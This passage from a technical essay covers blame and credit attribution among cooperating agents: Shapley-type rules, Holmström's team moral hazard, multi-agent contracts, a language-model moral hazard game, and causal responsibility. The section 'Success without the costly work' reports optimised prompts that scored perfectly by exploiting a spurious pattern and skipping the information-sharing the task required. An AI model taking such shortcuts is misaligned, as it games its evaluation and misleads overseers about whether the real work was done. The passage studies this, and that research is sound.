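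An equal split divides $\Delta$ by the number of agents, so every agent's blame falls whenever the team does better. But it lacks invariance. With $r = 0.9$, agent 2 gets a blame of 0.55 after the patch, although no action it could have taken would have changed the result. For a learning agent, this blame is just the shared team reward on a different scale. The incentive is sound here because no action is a burden to the agent taking it. Bengt Holmström's theorem about teams shows that dividing the whole result among the agents no longer gives a sound incentive once useful work is a burden to the agent doing it.

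The proposition still allows the Shapley value to work well on particular tasks. It works even in this game when $r$ is at least 1. The harmful term in its formula is the fall in what other agents could have achieved, so a designer who knows that partial fixes never take away a colleague's chance to do better can use the Shapley value safely.

### Responsibility as part of an agent's goals

Researchers still often choose the Shapley value because it has the properties that create the conflict. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* calls its division of credit fair because it has symmetry, invariance and full allocation. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) prove that a rule for dividing responsibility for a bad outcome has the same three properties. They also give agents a utility that combines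 reward with responsibility and show how to compute the equilibria, so the attribution rule directly affects what agents choose in their model.

In their example, two cars approach a junction in snow, and they crash if neither brakes. The first car would stop 80% of the time if it braked and the second 40%, so even if both braked there would be a 12% chance of a crash. Braking could therefore have cut the probability of a crash by 0.88, which is the responsibility to be divided. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24. If the first car had braked, the chance of a crash would have fallen to 20% and its responsibility to 0, so in this case the rule gives it the right incentive.

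Mu and Najib also prove a property they call monotonicity, which compares an agent's responsibility for different outcomes. For example, an agent's responsibility for a crash within two steps must be at least as great as its responsibility for a crash in the next step. The property does not cover how an agent's score changes when it behaves better.

Their formula gives the same scores as Shapley blame when the team objective is the probability of avoiding the bad outcome. The patch game therefore applies to it once the game's results are divided by 2, which turns them into probabilities. Agent 1's patch then cuts the risk of the bad outcome from 100% to 55% but raises the agent's responsibility from 0.50 to 0.55. An agent that weighs responsibility heavily would rather do nothing than apply the patch.

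### The Banzhaf index and max-efficient rationality

John Banzhaf introduced his index in 1965 to measure the power of voters. Applied to blame, it is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\left(\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}} - \Delta_S\right)$$

The Banzhaf index is the Shapley formula with equal weights for all $2^{n-1}$ groups that agent $i$ could join. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of weights for eight players. The Shapley value gives each group size the same total weight, one eighth. Under the Banzhaf index, groups of three or four get 55% of the weight because there are so many of them, and the empty group gets less than 1%.

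For blame, the comparison with the empty group is what matters for alignment. It measures agent $i$'s marginal contribution, which is what the agent could have gained alone with everyone else's conduct fixed. In any team of three or more, the Banzhaf index gives this comparison even less weight than the Shapley value does. For two agents the formulas are identical, so the Banzhaf index fails in the patch game just as the Shapley value does.

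*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) concludes that the index is unsuitable for dividing a payoff because it lacks full allocation. The index and the Shapley value belong to the same family of rules, and the paper notes that the Shapley value is the only one in that family with full allocation.

The Banzhaf index instead has a property called 2-efficiency, which means that if two agents merge into one, the merged agent's score equals the sum of their old scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) states that the index is the only rule of its general type with this property. In the job worth 9 that any two of three agents can finish, two agents could raise their joint credit under the Shapley value from 6 to 9 by merging. The Banzhaf index gives each of the three 4.5, so two of them already have 9 and gain nothing by merging.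 2-efficiency removes one way for owners to manipulate the list of agents, but it does not correct the agents' incentives within the task.

Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group more than that group could have prevented:

$$\max_{\beta}\ \sum_i \beta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i \le \Delta_S \ \text{ for every group } S$$

These limits don't always determine a single division. When both agents play 0 in the patch game, each can get at most 2, and so can the two together. They could get 1 each, or one could get 2 and the other 0. The rule therefore needs a separate tie-break, and it is symmetric only if the tie-break is.

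The rule cannot satisfy performance monotonicity, however it breaks ties. In the patch game, the blame it assigns always adds up to the full loss, and it assigns none to an agent that could not have helped. The earlier argument that did not assume symmetry therefore applies unchanged.

### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation as a compromise between marginal contribution and the Shapley value. It depends on which agents are pivotal. An agent is pivotal if there is at least one group whose possible gain would be larger with that agent than without it, or equivalently if its Shapley blame is above zero. The rule goes through every non-empty group and splits that group's possible gain equally among its pivotal members. It then divides each agent's total by the number of groups:

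$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1}\sum_{S \ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{p(S)}$$

Here $p(S)$ is the number of pivotal agents in $S$. Agents that are not pivotal get 0, so the rule has invariance.

The rule replaces full allocation with a weaker guarantee that the total blame equals the average of $\Delta_S$ over all non-empty groups. No group could have gained more than the full team, so this total never exceeds $\Delta$, but it is often much less.

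It also has a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which holds only if an agent's change leaves the same agents pivotal. If agent $i$ improves the team's result by some amount, the best result that a group containing $i$ could reach stays the same, because the agents outside the group haven't changed. The group's possible gain therefore falls by exactly that amount. Agent $i$'s blame uses only groups that contain it, so every term in its blame falls if the divisors $p(S)$ stay the same. The Shapley formula lacks this guarantee because it also subtracts the gains of groups without agent $i$, which can rise or fall.

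In the patch game, the divisors change. When both agents play 0, both are pivotal, so agent 1's blame is

$$\tfrac13\left(2 + \tfrac22\right) = 1$$

After the patch, agent 2 is no longer pivotal. Agent 1 now carries the pair's whole possible gain, where before it carried half, and its blame is

$$\tfrac13\big((2-r) + (2-r)\big) = \tfrac23(2-r)$$

If $r$ is 0.4, agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 1.07 even though the team is better off. The weaker guarantee does not apply to this case, because agent 1's change altered the set of pivotal agents.

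Using a yes-or-no test for who is pivotal has other odd effects. Suppose agent 1 could have added 10 to the result and agent 2 could have added 1, whatever the other did. The Shapley value assigns them blame of 10 and 1. Average participation assigns them 5.17 and 2.17, so agent 2's blame is more than twice what it could have added. If agent 2 could have added only 0.01, its blame would still be 1.67. If it could have added nothing, its blame would drop to zero and agent 1's would jump from about 5 to 6.67.

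Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that average participation is the only rule that satisfies its weaker form of full allocation, symmetry, invariance and two further conditions. These two conditions compare situations with the same pivotal agents. Under the first, an agent's blame can't be lower in the situation where every group containing it had at least as much to gain. Under the second, if the gains of one pivotal agent's groups grow by more than those of another's, the first agent's blame must rise by at least as much as the second's. The uniqueness proof is only as persuasive as the last two conditions, which are far less obvious requirements than full allocation or invariance.

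### Five rules compared

The comparison by Triantafyllou and colleagues covers three more properties. Validity means the total blame is at most $\Delta$. Rationality means no group gets more blame than the loss it could have prevented. Contribution monotonicity, the condition from Young's theorem, means an agent's blame depends only on what it would add to each group and never falls when all those amounts rise.

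| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full allocation | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |
| Rationality | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
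| Performance monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker form |

Only marginal contribution always satisfies performance monotonicity, and only the Shapley value satisfies full allocation. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best, because no ranking of these properties suits every case of blame.

Counting how many properties each rule has is a poor way to choose between them, because a rule that never blames anyone has every property in the table except full allocation. Dividing marginal contribution by the number of agents gives a rule with the same six properties. This rule satisfies rationality because an agent could never have gained more alone than a group containing it, so each member of a group $S$ gets at most $\Delta_S/n$, and all of them together get at most $\Delta_S$.

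The variant is still useful as an incentive, since an agent's blame falls by a fixed fraction of any improvement it makes. Its weakness, inherited from marginal contribution, is that it assigns no blame when only a joint change would have helped. Average participation does assign some blame in such cases, which is the best reason to accept its exceptions.

### An agent that corrects another's mistakes

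The patch game was built to produce a contradiction, so it can't show whether the Shapley value's fault appears in tasks not designed for that purpose. A better test is the grid experiment of Triantafyllou and colleagues, in which agent 1 steers a figure and agent 2 can override it. The figure starts on the top or left edge of an eight-by-eight grid and has to reach the opposite corner, which earns 1 point. Entering most cells loses 0.01 points, but some lose 0.02 and the dangerous ones lose 0.5.

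With probability 0.4, agent 1 takes the best available step. Otherwise it follows its own habits, which mix good steering with steering by a wrong map that shows penalty cells as ordinary ones. If agent 2 overrides agent 1, the figure takes the best step, but the team receives a penalty of 0.05. Both agents choose at the same moment, so agent 2 must decide whether to override before it can see agent 1's choice.

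The researchers varied agent 2's estimate of that probability from 0 to 1, had the agent compute its best policy for each value, and repeated the runs with 10 random seeds. The team does best when the estimate matches the true value, 0.4, so a rule with performance monotonicity must give agent 2 its lowest blame there. Marginal contribution and average participation passed this test, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index failed it.

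Half of agent 2's blame under the Shapley formula depends on how its overrides would turn out if agent 1 steered perfectly. Every override would be wasted in that case, so the formula probably encourages agent 2 to override too rarely.

Consider a single step, on a route that a perfect agent 1 would also take, and ignore everything after it. If agent 1 has a probability $p$ of entering a dangerous cell instead of an ordinary one, an override saves $0.49p$ on average and costs 0.05. It helps the team if $p$ is above about 10%. But the override changes agent 2's Shapley blame by

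$$\tfrac12(0.05 - 0.49p) + \tfrac12(0.05) = 0.05 - 0.245p$$

which is negative only if $p$ is above about 20%. Between 10% and 20%, agent 2 gets less blame for letting the risk stand. A rule meant to hold a supervising agent to account would thus teach it to intervene too rarely.

Average participation avoids this because both agents stay pivotal when agent 2 makes some overrides and agent 1 makes some mistakes. Agent 2's blame is then a fixed number minus half of the team's result, so it falls whenever the team's result rises.

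Max-efficient rationality gave agent 2 the same blame as marginal contribution because of the tie-break. Whenever several divisions were possible, the researchers chose the one that gave agent 2 the most blame. With two agents, that amount always equals agent 2's marginal contribution, and agent 1 gets the rest. The experiment didn't test agent 1's incentives. In the patch game, the same tie-break would give agent 1 no blame for leaving the machine broken and 1.1 for patching it.

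## When useful work is costly and hard to see

In the games so far, no action burdened the agent that chose it, but much useful work does. Work tires people, and a program that checks another agent's answer uses time and computing power it could have devoted to its own task. If others share the benefits of this effort but cannot observe it, an agent has an incentive to withhold it. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

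Costs also change the team objective. $J$ is now the surplus, the team's output minus the total cost of the agents' effort. Each agent's score is its pay minus the cost of its own effort.

### Two agents who share their output

Suppose two agents choose effort levels $e_1$ and $e_2$. Their output is $e_1 + e_2$, and each agent's effort costs it $e_i^2/2$, so

$$J = e_1 + e_2 - \tfrac12 e_1^2 - \tfrac12 e_2^2$$

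Extra effort raises output at a rate of 1 and the agent's cost at a rate of $e_i$. The surplus is therefore largest when each agent's effort is 1, which gives an output of 2, total costs of 1 and a surplus of 1.

If the agents split the output equally, each receives only half of what its extra effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 1/2. The output is then 1, the costs are 0.25 and the surplus is 0.75. Equal division fails the alignment test because, when both agents are at effort 1, agent 1 can raise its own score from 0.5 to 0.625 by cutting its effort to 1/2, which lowers the surplus from 1 to 0.875. If both agents do this, each scores only 0.375.

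The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. With $n$ agents and equal shares, each agent exerts effort $1/n$ and the team produces a surplus of $1 - 1/(2n)$, compared with a maximum of $n/2$.

| Agents | Effort of each under equal shares | Surplus under equal shares | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

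Unequal fractions don't help in this example. If agent 1 gets three quarters of the output and agent 2 gets one quarter, agent 1 works harder, agent 2 works less, and the surplus falls to about 0.69.

### Why no division of the output works

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced the problem to the requirement that the agents' pay add up to the team's output. He proved that if pay can depend only on total output and the agents always divide exactly that total among themselves, no way of dividing it makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium.

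At the efficient level of effort, a little more effort costs an agent as much as it adds to output. An agent will choose that level only if its pay rises by the full amount of any small rise in output, which is a slope of 1. With $n$ agents, the slopes must therefore sum to $n$. But total pay equals output, so the slopes sum to 1, and the agents in a team of two or more cannot all have the incentive to choose the efficient level.

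Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) call this a "fake proof", because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly. The full proof also covers rules with sudden drops in pay, such as a fine for missing a target, and the two-agent example shows how it works. Suppose one agent cuts its effort from 1 by a small amount $d$. Output falls by $d$, and the agent saves $d - d^2/2$ in effort. Nobody can tell which agent slackened, so a rule that deters both must cut each agent's pay by at least that saving. The two cuts total at least $2d - d^2$, which is more than $d$ whenever $d$ is below 1. But a rule that always pays out the whole output can cut total pay by only $d$, so it can't deter both agents.

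Full allocation causes the problem here, as it did in the impossibility result for blame. A designer who trains software can often drop this requirement, because nobody has to fund a training reward. Each agent's reward can be the whole output minus the cost of its own effort. This reward differs from $J$ only by the other agents' costs, so it is a difference utility and therefore factored, though it is a noisy learning signal in a large team. A firm with a fixed sum to pay out needs another remedy.

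### An outsider who absorbs the difference

Holmström's remedy is a principal who owns the project but does not work in the team. The principal can run a pay scheme in which the team's payments do not add up to the value of its output. Holmström argues that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate therefore have an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything among their members.

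In the two-agent example, the principal could pay each agent the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each agent's pay then rises by 1 for each extra unit of output, so both choose an effort of 1. The output is 2, each agent receives 1 and the principal breaks even.

This scheme gives the agents the right incentives, but it lets the principal profit when the team does badly. If the output falls to 1.5, the agents get 0.5 each and the principal keeps 0.5. The principal could therefore secretly offer agent 1 a bribe of 0.2 to halve its effort. Agent 1 would lose 0.5 in pay but save 0.375 in effort, so with the bribe it would be 0.075 better off. The principal would gain 0.3 after paying the bribe, and agent 2 would lose 0.5.

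### Group penalties

Border describes a simpler scheme that pays every agent a fixed bonus if the output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, a bonus of 0.9 for an output of 2 is enough. An agent that does its part comes out 0.4 ahead after subtracting 0.5 for its effort, while an agent that does slightly less loses the whole bonus.

The threat must be believable, and the agents would rather share finished output than see it destroyed, so somebody outside the team usually has to hold the money. The scheme also has bad equilibria. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 would need effort costing 2 to earn 0.9, so both may do nothing. The agents might also settle on efforts of 0.7 and 1.3, which reach the target at a total cost of 1.09 instead of 1. Neither has a reason to change, because the bonus still covers the harder worker's cost of 0.845. If the output also depends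 on chance, slightly less effort makes failure only slightly more likely, so the penalty must be larger to have the same effect, and it will sometimes fall on agents who all did their work.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmström's remedy does not generally work for agents who dislike risk, but that a contract can sometimes get such agents to work efficiently without an outsider. Rasmusen's "massacre" contract punishes all but one of the agents when output is low and gives the fines to the one who is spared. The money stays in the team, but each agent fears the gamble more than a certain loss of the same average size. However, a poor result can ruin people who did nothing wrong.

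A gentler penalty is possible when teams keep working together. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that such teams can, in theory, reach efficient effort through self-enforcing bonuses, because anyone who breaks the agreement loses its future benefits. This works only if agents remember past conduct and care enough about later rounds. Keeping teams small also helps. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when only the joint output is visible, and that US employment data fit this prediction.

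### Monitoring

If the principal in the two-agent example could see what each agent produced, moral hazard would disappear. Paying each agent its own output gives both a slope of 1, and the payments still add up to the total. Holmström's article therefore also analyses which kinds of monitoring provide useful information. But monitoring uses resources, and an agent paid only for visible work has no reason to do work that the measure misses.

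The advice about full allocation also reverses when the principal can see individual results. In *Luce contracts*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024) study agents who work on separate tasks for a principal who can see which of them succeed and has a fixed budget with no other use. They prove that the best contracts always divide the whole budget among the agents who succeeded.

Suppose two agents each choose a probability of success $p$ at a cost of $p^2$, and the budget is 1. Three contracts give very different results.

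| Contract | Each agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Successful agents share the whole budget equally | 40% |
| Each successful agent gets half the budget, whatever the other does | 25% |
| Each gets half the budget, but only if both succeed | 0% |

The bonus for joint success fails because each agent's effort earns nothing unless the other also succeeds, and at these costs both give up. Sharing the whole budget works best because an agent who succeeds alone gets all of it. But it also makes the agents rivals, since each earns more when the other fails. On these separate tasks neither agent can affect the other's work, but in a real team the same contract could reward sabotage or a refusal to help.

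### Contracts that pay agents unequally

Suppose monitoring is impossible, and the principal wants to keep as much of the output as it can. A recent line of research asks which agents it should pay to work, and how much. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, consider a project worth 1 if it succeeds, where each agent either works at a cost $c_i$ or does nothing. The principal promises agent $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the value. If the agent's work raises the chance of success by $m_i$, given what the others do, it gains $\alpha_i m_i$ by working. The smallest share that makes it work is therefore

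$$\alpha_i = \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

Agents whose work overlaps need large shares of a project's value to make working worthwhile. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, working costs each of two agents 0.25, and the project succeeds half the time if one works and three quarters of the time if both do. One agent working alone needs a share of 0.5. If both work, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so each needs a share of 1. The principal would have to promise them twice the project's value in total, so it pays only one agent.

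This can mean losing useful work. If the cost were 0.2, the surplus would be 0.35 with both agents working and 0.30 with one, but the two shares would still add up to 1.6. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) points out that a principal can get efficient effort from one agent by giving it the full value, but several agents would free-ride on one another. The paper also proves that when an agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one, the best surplus of any team whose shares sum to at most 1 is no more than 5 times what the principal can keep for itself. There is no such limit when agents make each other more productive.

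One agent's contract also affects the others' effort. According to *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), when a principal raises one member's incentive to work, teammates whose work complements that member's also work harder, while those whose work can be replaced by it have an incentive to free-ride.

The formula for $\alpha_i$ can unfairly give a larger share to the agent who contributes less. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example with two agents who each have a cost of 0.05. Agent 1 adds 0.5 to the chance of success and agent 2 adds 0.25. The cheapest contract gives agent 1 a share of 10% and agent 2 a share of 20%, even though agent 1 contributes twice as much. The principal pays each agent just enough to make working worthwhile, and agent 2 needs a larger share because its work does less to raise its chance of being paid.

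They propose a fairness test in which two agents imagine swapping shares, and everyone then reconsiders whether to work. The contract is fair if neither of the two would gain from the swap. In this example, agent 1 would gain even though agent 2 would stop working, so the cheapest contract fails. The best fair contract sets a minimum share and gives more only to agents who wouldn't work without it. Applying their formula to the example gives a minimum of 13.3%.

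| Contract | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Principal keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 10% | 20% | 0.525 |
| Fair under the swap test | 13.3% | 20% | 0.500 |
| Equal pay | 20% | 20% | 0.450 |

Both agents work under all three contracts, so fairness here only moves money from the principal to agent 1. In other cases it can also reduce the team's output. With equal pay, the principal keeps 0.45, the same as it would by paying agent 1 alone. If agent 2's cost rose to 0.06, a principal bound to equal pay would do better without agent 2, even though agent 2's work adds 0.25 to the expected output and a principal free to pay unequally would still want both agents.

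Equal pay is expensive because every agent must get the share of the one who is hardest to motivate. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, calculate the worst case exactly for two agents. If the higher payment may be at most $\beta$ times the lower one, the best unrestricted contract earns the principal up to

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta + 1}}$$

times as much as the best restricted one. That is 1.71 times under equal pay and 1.5 times if one agent may get three times as much as the other. For large teams, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, show that the worst-case ratio under equal pay grows without limit, though very slowly, in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$. A modest amount of inequality removes most of the problem. Ding and colleagues prove that if payments may differ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 for a team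 of 100, the principal can always keep at least a third of the unrestricted amount. The swap test is cheaper still than equal pay, since the best contract that passes it can earn up to about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract.

### A moral hazard game for language models

All of these results assume that agents compare their own costs and benefits. Language models may not, because they learn from human writing and from training that often rewards helpfulness. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this with a text game.

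In the main version, two agents each have a case with four options, and each option has a visible value (for example, 13, 8, 6 and 2). One option in each case is unsafe, and the correct final choice is the most valuable safe one. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but it can query to find the unsafe option in its partner's case. Querying deducts 0.10 from its reward and uses up the turn in which it could have answered an easy local question for a reward of 0.35. An agent that queries may then post an anonymous warning before both agents make their final choices. An agent earns 0.15 if its own final choice is correct, and each earns another 0.50 if both choices are correct.

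Malenfant derives the payoffs on the assumption that agents pass on what they learn, use the warnings they get, and choose wrongly without one.

| Agent's action | Payoff if the partner queries | Payoff if the partner answers locally |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer locally | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query, but neither gains by switching alone, whether both query or both answer locally. An agent should query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will. If the query cost rises above 0.15, mutual querying is no longer an equilibrium, although both agents would still prefer it to mutual local answers until the cost reaches 0.30.

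To separate incentives from trust, Malenfant also ran a version in which a scripted partner always cooperates. If the tested agent queries, the team is certain to succeed, and if it answers locally, the team is certain to fail. Success is worth 1 to the two agents together, and the tested agent receives a share $\alpha$ of it. For a query cost of $k$, querying changes its payoff by $\alpha - 0.35 - k$, so an agent that maximises its own payoff should start to query at

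$$\alpha^* = 0.35 + k$$

This is the contract formula again, with the agent's cost, $0.35 + k$, divided by a marginal contribution of 1. Holmström's limit applies when the shares the two agents need add up to more than 1. At a query cost of 0.10, each agent needs a share of 0.45, and both can have one. At 0.20, each needs 0.55, and no division of the credit gives both enough, even though the query is well worth its cost to the pair.

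### Who helps at a private loss

Malenfant tested five large models on 67 combinations of cost and share, with 3,015 decisions for each model. The prompt set out the payoffs and instructed the agent to maximise its own payoff. When asked separately which action had the higher payoff, every model answered at least 99.7% of the questions correctly.

The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model queried. "Just below" means that querying would lose the agent 0.05, and "just above" means that it would gain the agent 0.05.

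| Model | Just below the boundary | At the boundary | Just above it | All cases with a private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

Three models began to query more than half the time at close to the predicted share. Across nine query costs, their switching points differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every combination, so they had no switching point to measure.

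Just below the boundary, Opus usually followed its own payoff but, oddly, helped more often when helping reduced that payoff more. The models also wrote short reasons for their choices. Opus sometimes explained that it overrode the payoff because a local answer would lead its partner to an unsafe option. Fable gave this explanation almost every time, and in one case refused to trade its partner's safety for "a tiny private gain". These reasons fit the choices but do not prove what caused them.

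Fable's helpfulness did not carry over to the full game, where its partner was another copy of the model and a query was not guaranteed to lead to success. The next table gives query rates in that game.

| Query cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
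| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Teams of Fable agents did not succeed at any cost level. Sol never accepted a private loss in the scripted test, but it queried in most cases at costs of 0.20 and 0.30, where mutual querying is no longer an equilibrium. A model's behaviour in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

The models differed more in larger teams. With ten agents, an agent should query only if it thinks each of the other nine is about 99% likely to do so. Opus's query rate fell from 90% in teams of two to 15% in teams of ten. Sol's stayed at 96%, but its teams of ten succeeded only 69% of the time because all ten agents had to choose correctly.

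Many smaller models failed for reasons unrelated to incentives. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, queried 78% of the time, but only 9% of its opportunities ended with the partner receiving and using a correct warning. A team score alone doesn't show whether an agent refused to help or tried and failed.

### Success without the costly work

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews the transcripts and scores of its own attempts, then rewrites its instructions to score higher. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Some of the gain may have come from following the required format, which fewer than half of Muse's original responses did. But the agents were now succeeding without the information the game was built to make them share.

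They could do this because, in the main version of the game, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. The agents were never told this, but the pattern showed up in scores over many rounds. All three of Muse's optimised prompts included a rule to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and choose the second most valuable.

To confirm that the agents relied on this pattern, Malenfant kept the optimised prompts fixed and changed which options were unsafe.

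| Which option is unsafe | Muse, original prompt | Muse, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most valuable | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| Unrelated to value | 89.1% | 12.5% |
| Always the least valuable | 100.0% | 0.0% |

For Opus, GEPA also produced three prompts that all reached 100% team success on the original game. One made the agents query every time, and it kept working after the change. The other two used the shortcut, and their success rates fell to 12.5% and 0%, as Muse's did. Team success on the original game therefore could not be used to tell which prompts relied on the shortcut.

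The fault lay in the training cases, not in attribution. They made the shortcut, which works only in those cases, look like the best way to serve the team. An agent that uses the shortcut also has time to answer its local question, so it earns 1.0 per round, compared with 0.55 for one that queries. Every agent's score and the team's score rose together.

### Credit for information that makes a difference

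Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, changes both the cases and the credit. For every visible situation, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It then replays each version with the agent querying and answering locally, and measures how much the team gains from the query over the best local answer, after all costs. The agent's credit for querying is the smallest of the four gains, or zero if any gain is negative.

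The method improves the instructions in stages. It first teaches agents when to query, with the later steps scripted to go well. It then teaches them how to write the warning and how to use one. In the last stage, the agents do every step themselves. Without the stages, a useful query could look worthless just because the partner ignored the warning.

With CREDIT, teams of Muse and Opus agents queried and succeeded every time, whichever options were unsafe. Three small open models also improved, though less. On the original game, OLMo-7B's success rate rose from 2.9% under GEPA to 42.2% under CREDIT. Its agents queried 99% of the time and nearly always passed on the right fact, but they often failed to act on the warnings they received.

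The credit formula may have contributed little to the best results, which probably came mostly from the matched cases and the separate stages. In the final stage, every Opus prompt earned zero credit on all 32 validation cases, and Muse's prompts earned credit on only 1 to 6 of them. The smallest gain is often negative because an agent without a warning may guess correctly, which avoids the penalty for a query. The search stopped anyway because the combined score had passed its threshold.

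CREDIT made the agents reliable when the pattern changed, but they also query when there is no need. When the least valuable option is always the unsafe one, an agent can avoid it without querying by choosing the most valuable option. Opus still queried every time, and by Malenfant's measure none of those queries improved the result. Querying lowers an agent's reward, and each agent earned 0.55 where it could have earned 1.0.

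### Whether models need aligned incentives

Some trained models will do work for a teammate even when it lowers their own payoff and earns them no reward. Fable did so almost always when the prompt spelled out the harm to its partner. This willingness is a weak basis for a design because it largely disappeared in the full game. Sol and Nemotron were following a prompt to maximise their own payoff, so the results don't show that they are selfish.

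The models' obedience is the stronger reason to get the incentives right. In 1,395 decisions where querying helped the team but lowered the agent's own payoff, neither of the two models ever helped. The better a model follows its assigned objective, the more reliably a misaligned rule will stop it from doing useful work. More deliberation may have the same effect. Malenfant cites an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) in which language models choosing contracts and effort levels came closer to game theory's predictions when they deliberated more.

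For software agents, the incentive to query is easy to correct. The shares in Malenfant's scripted test had to add up to 1, but training rewards don't have to. If the penalty for querying is 0.20 and each agent gets credit for the full value of success, querying raises an agent's score by 0.45, but under equal shares it lowers the score by 0.05.

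## Blame for one particular failure

The rules so far score an agent's policy by its effect on the team's average result. After a crash or a corrupted database, people usually want to know which actions caused that one event, and the policy's score may not show this. A checking agent that catches 99 errors in 100 has a good policy, but an error it missed may still have reached the customer.

### When two faults are each enough

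Lawyers commonly start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

Suppose agent 1 writes code with a bug that crashes a program, and agent 2 gives the program a wrong setting that would also crash it. Removing either fault alone would not have prevented the crash, so neither passes the test. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match, either of which alone would have burned the forest down.

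Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by asking whether the outcome would depend on the act in slightly different circumstances. In plain steps, the repaired test works like this:

1. Write down a causal model. It lists the relevant variables (is there a bug, is the setting wrong, does the program crash) and gives an equation for how each depends on the others.
2. Check that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
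3. Look for a contingency, which is a change to other variables that makes the outcome depend on the suspected cause.
4. Check that the contingency doesn't produce the result by itself. With the suspected cause in place, the outcome must still happen under the contingency, even if events along the causal path keep the values they really had.
5. Remove any part of the suspected cause that makes no difference.

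Under the contingency that the setting is correct, the program crashes with the bug and runs without it, so the bug is a cause. The wrong setting is a cause by the same argument.

Step 4 rules out backups that never came into play. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but it passes the repaired test under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw passes step 3 in the same way but fails step 4. His rock never hit the bottle, and if we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

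This works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hit. In a cruder model with variables only for who threw, both throws are causes. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because a disagreement about causes becomes one about which model fits the world better. However, a company whose agent is under suspicion also has a reason to argue for the cruder model.

### Degrees of responsibility

A cause is all or nothing, so it doesn't yet give a score. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility as

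$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the act is not a cause at all, its degree is 0. Their main example is an election with 11 voters.

| Vote | Other votes that must change first | Responsibility of each majority voter | Total for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
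| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

Any majority voter could have reversed a 6–5 vote alone, but in an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered. The totals in the last column follow from the definition and show that the rule lacks full allocation.

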